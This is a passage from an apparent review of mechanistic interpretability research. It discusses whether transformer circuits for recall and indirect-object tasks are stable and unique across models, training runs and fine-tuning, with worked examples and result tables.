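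The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models, which is encouraging for two-layer recall networks. Training with AdamW, an optimizer that steadily shrinks the weights, made heads in the deeper models more alike across runs and hardly changed how well the models predicted text. The residual stream was more stable than the heads, but Bali and colleagues used a different similarity measure for the stream, so the size of that difference is hard to interpret.

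### Different algorithms for the same task

The algorithm can change with the architecture. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny networks on a symbolic version of the recipient task. Given "John Mary Mary" and a marker, the network must answer John, the name that appears once. With six names, only 60 sequences are possible.

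A network with one layer and one head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. With two heads in one layer, it was always right. Roughly, one head adds both names to the stream, and the other adds the right name and subtracts the wrong one:

$$(\text{John} + \text{Mary}) + (\text{John} - \text{Mary}) = 2\,\text{John}.$$

A network with two layers of one head each did about as well by a different method, in which the second head used the first head's output. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's query cut accuracy by about 100%, compared with 93% for the value and 27% for the key. An induction circuit, by contrast, depends mainly on the key. Adhikari changed the architecture as well as the random start, so this experiment does not show that two runs of the same network would learn different algorithms.

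### Several explanations of a single network

Even in one trained network, more than one circuit may pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Two explanations can fit the same network. For example, an invented network has inputs $a$ and $b$ and two hidden units, and it outputs 1 if the hidden units' values sum to more than 2.5.

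| $a$ | $b$ | $h_1 = \max(0,\,3a-2b)$ | $h_2 = \max(0,\,3b-2a)$ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Two accounts of the network are consistent with every row, depending on the threshold above which a unit counts as "on". With a threshold of 2, $h_1$ detects $a$ without $b$, $h_2$ detects $b$ without $a$, and the output answers 1 when either is on. With a threshold of 0.5, $h_1$ copies $a$, $h_2$ copies $b$, and the output alone computes XOR.

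Patching can decide between these accounts. We insert $h_1 = 1$ from the last row into the first. If $h_1$ copied $a$, the network would behave as if $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0, and would answer 1. But the sum is only 1, so the network answers 0, as the two-detector account predicts.

In the trained XOR network, which had two hidden layers of three units, many more explanations passed the tests. Méloux and colleagues found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly with everything else deleted. On average, the units in each subnetwork could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways. They also chose two candidate algorithms in advance and used patching to test where the network might implement them. Both algorithms passed, in a total of 159 different placements.

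Some of this variety is harmless. If either of two induction heads can do the lookup alone, the first head, the second head and the pair are three faithful circuits, but all describe the same redundancy. Different interpretations of the same units are a more serious problem, because they can predict different answers after an ablation.

The median number of explanations from the subnetwork search rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, which suggests that fewer explanations fit a more demanding task. XOR has only four inputs apart from noise, whereas a recall network must handle a huge number of lists, and the five-step account predicts how it should respond when a single key changes. It may therefore be easier to identify a single explanation for recall, but Méloux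 and colleagues did not test recall or any transformer.

They also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. Several may work equally well for predicting and controlling the network. But passing the usual tests is not enough to establish which algorithm the network runs, and choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

### An indirect-object circuit in Qwen2.5

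Khemais found his circuits for choosing between two names in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which nobody had trained on his tasks. He first tried four kinds of prompt, with five pairs of each. The model gave clear, opposite answers in all five pairs only when the prompts were about which of two people received something.

This task resembles recall because the model has to select the answer from the prompt and copy it, but the prompt contains no list of keys and values. In recall, the answer is the token next to the earlier occurrence of the repeated token, whereas in this task the repeated name is the giver, so the answer is the other name.

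The search covered 336 attention heads and 28 MLP layers, for a total of 364 components. For each pair of prompts, it added components greedily until it had six, and pruning removed none of them. Head 9 in layer 25 was in all five circuits, and another head was in four. The other 16 components each appeared in at most three circuits, and most appeared in only one. Two random sets of six would share 0.1 components on average, so the overlap is far greater than chance. However, the circuits come from different prompts in one model, so this overlap doesn't show whether they recur across training runs.

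| Names | Recovery | Collapse ratio | Patching-ablation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John | 1.000 | 0.245 | 0.678 |
| Alice, Bob | 0.963 | 0.224 | 0.489 |
| Sarah, Tom | 0.999 | 0.168 | 0.546 |
| Anna, Mike | 1.000 | 0.761 | 0.852 |
| Lucy, Sam | 0.673 | 0.396 | 0.224 |

For the collapse ratio, Khemais set the whole circuit's output to zero on both prompts and divided the remaining difference between their margins by the original difference. A ratio of 0 means the two prompts end up with the same margin, and 1 means the difference is as large as before. The last column compares the effect of patching with the effect of zeroing the circuit on one prompt. Here, 0 means the two effects are equal, and 1 means they differ by as much as a complete recovery.

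A low ratio does not prove a collapse in the sense used for the marker task. The margins for Mary and John were 8.20 and −6.37, a difference of 14.57, so a ratio of 0.245 leaves a difference of 3.57 logits. With margins of 2 and −1.57, for example, the model would still answer both prompts correctly. Khemais also does not compare the result with that of zeroing six random components.

The mismatch between patching and zeroing is clearest in the Anna and Mike circuit. Patching the circuit recovered the whole difference, but zeroing it left 76% of the difference. So the circuit can carry the answer, even though the model distinguishes the two prompts largely without it. Khemais calls the overall result mixed, which seems right.

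### Generalized Associative Recall in Vicuna-33B

*Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a task much closer to recall, called Generalized Associative Recall. In ordinary recall, the query repeats a key from the list, and the answer repeats the value beside it. The generalized task replaces one or both of these repetitions with another relation. For example, given "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of", the model has to answer "animal". It must find Mary's pair in the prompt and use the memorised fact that a dog is an animal. Other versions add "not" or ask for a yes or no.

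The full set has 384 tasks. GPT-4, an older model, averaged 71.5% on them, and its accuracy fell below 40% when both relations changed and the statement was negative.

Ni and colleagues picked eight tasks that Vicuna-33B, a language model with 60 layers and 52 attention heads per layer, usually got right. They traced the circuits backwards from the output with a gradient approximation to patching, choosing by hand whether to follow a head's query, key or value at each step.

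Parts of the circuits recurred from task to task. These included induction heads, which passed information to later heads rather than producing the answer themselves. Four heads in layers 14 and 15 compared a statement with the facts in the prompt, two becoming active when it was true and two when it was false. The "true" heads also took part when the model had to produce a word, by responding to the worked example at the start of the prompt. The heads that retrieved the answer varied with the relation. The larger model therefore reuses some steps and changes others, whereas a small recall network needs only one fixed lookup.

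Ni and colleagues tested several groups of heads by forcing each head to put all its attention on the position it was supposed to read. Doing this to all the chosen groups together raised Vicuna-33B's accuracy close to that of Llama-3-70B, and above it on negative statements. Because this intervention relies on the researchers knowing the right position, they also tried borrowing attention weights from whichever other head in the model came closest to the desired pattern. This also helped, but less.

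For yes-or-no questions, the researchers activated the "true" heads and disabled the "false" heads when the correct answer was yes, and did the reverse when it was no. Average accuracy rose by 17% in Vicuna-7B, 14% in Vicuna-13B and 6% in Vicuna-33B, which had less room to improve. Because the intervention relied on knowing the correct answer, the gain shows that these heads can steer the model's answer, but not how much the model depends on them without intervention. Heads with the same role recur in all three models, but the researchers had to locate them separately in each one.

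*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes one algorithm for learning from examples in a prompt, which three pretrained models implement with different arrangements of heads. In Qwen, removing heads one at a time reveals 24 that suppress the right answer. In Llama, none of the 288 heads tested changed the margin by more than 0.12 when removed alone, but removing the top 24 together raised it by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. Testing heads only one at a time would therefore have missed this role in Llama.

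### Circuits that move during further training

A circuit can also change during a single training run while the network's accuracy stays high. In one of the Pythia runs, accuracy on the recipient task stayed between 94% and 100% from training step 20,000 to the end. Over that period, the share of prompts on which the best single head could carry the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest sufficient set of heads that He and colleagues found ranged from one head to five, and its size changed twelve times between successive checkpoints.

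Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026; a different Chen from the study of filler tokens) report in *Navigating by Old Maps* that fine-tuning has a similar effect. They fine-tuned the pretrained model Mistral-7B on a target task together with a general question-answering task. Before and after fine-tuning, they measured how much corrupting each connection changed the output. They then added up the absolute changes in these effects and scaled the sum to get a distance. If one connection's effect falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and another's rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the distance is 1.2 before scaling. A distance of 0 means no change, but a distance of 1 has no special meaning. The table gives distances in units of 0.00001.

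| Target task | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Facts (FEVER) | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Facts (zsRE) | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 |

Fine-tuning changed attention more than the MLP layers in all four tasks, and attention changed most in the two tasks that depend on handling the prompt. Circuits also changed when the model answered every target question correctly before fine-tuning. On three such sets of 500 questions, the attention distance was between 0.80 and 1.07.

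Part of the distance may be measurement error. Stability in the table is the rank correlation between circuits extracted from two random fifths of the data, where 1 means identical rankings. The tasks with the largest distances also had the least stable circuits, so some of that distance could come from the choice of examples. Comparing two circuits extracted from the same weights with different examples would show how much distance the choice of examples produces.

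The practical test does not depend on that measure. Engineers sometimes locate a behaviour's components and then train only those. Chen and colleagues compared this with training the same number of randomly chosen components. On arithmetic, across nine circuit sizes, final accuracy was 0.71 to 0.76 with located components and 0.72 to 0.75 with random ones. For making the model forget induction, the forgetting score was 0.955 with located components and 0.952 with random ones. For a set of biology facts, the scores were 0.736 and 0.716. The researchers attribute that larger advantage to facts residing in MLP layers, which move less, but a gap of 0.02 only modestly supports this explanation.

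Chen and colleagues got clearly higher accuracy on arithmetic and on the general task when they located the components in the fine-tuned model rather than beforehand. They fine-tuned all the weights, extracted the circuit from the result, then returned to the original model and trained only the components in that circuit. This is more a demonstration than a practical method, because it requires the full training run that locating the components was meant to avoid.
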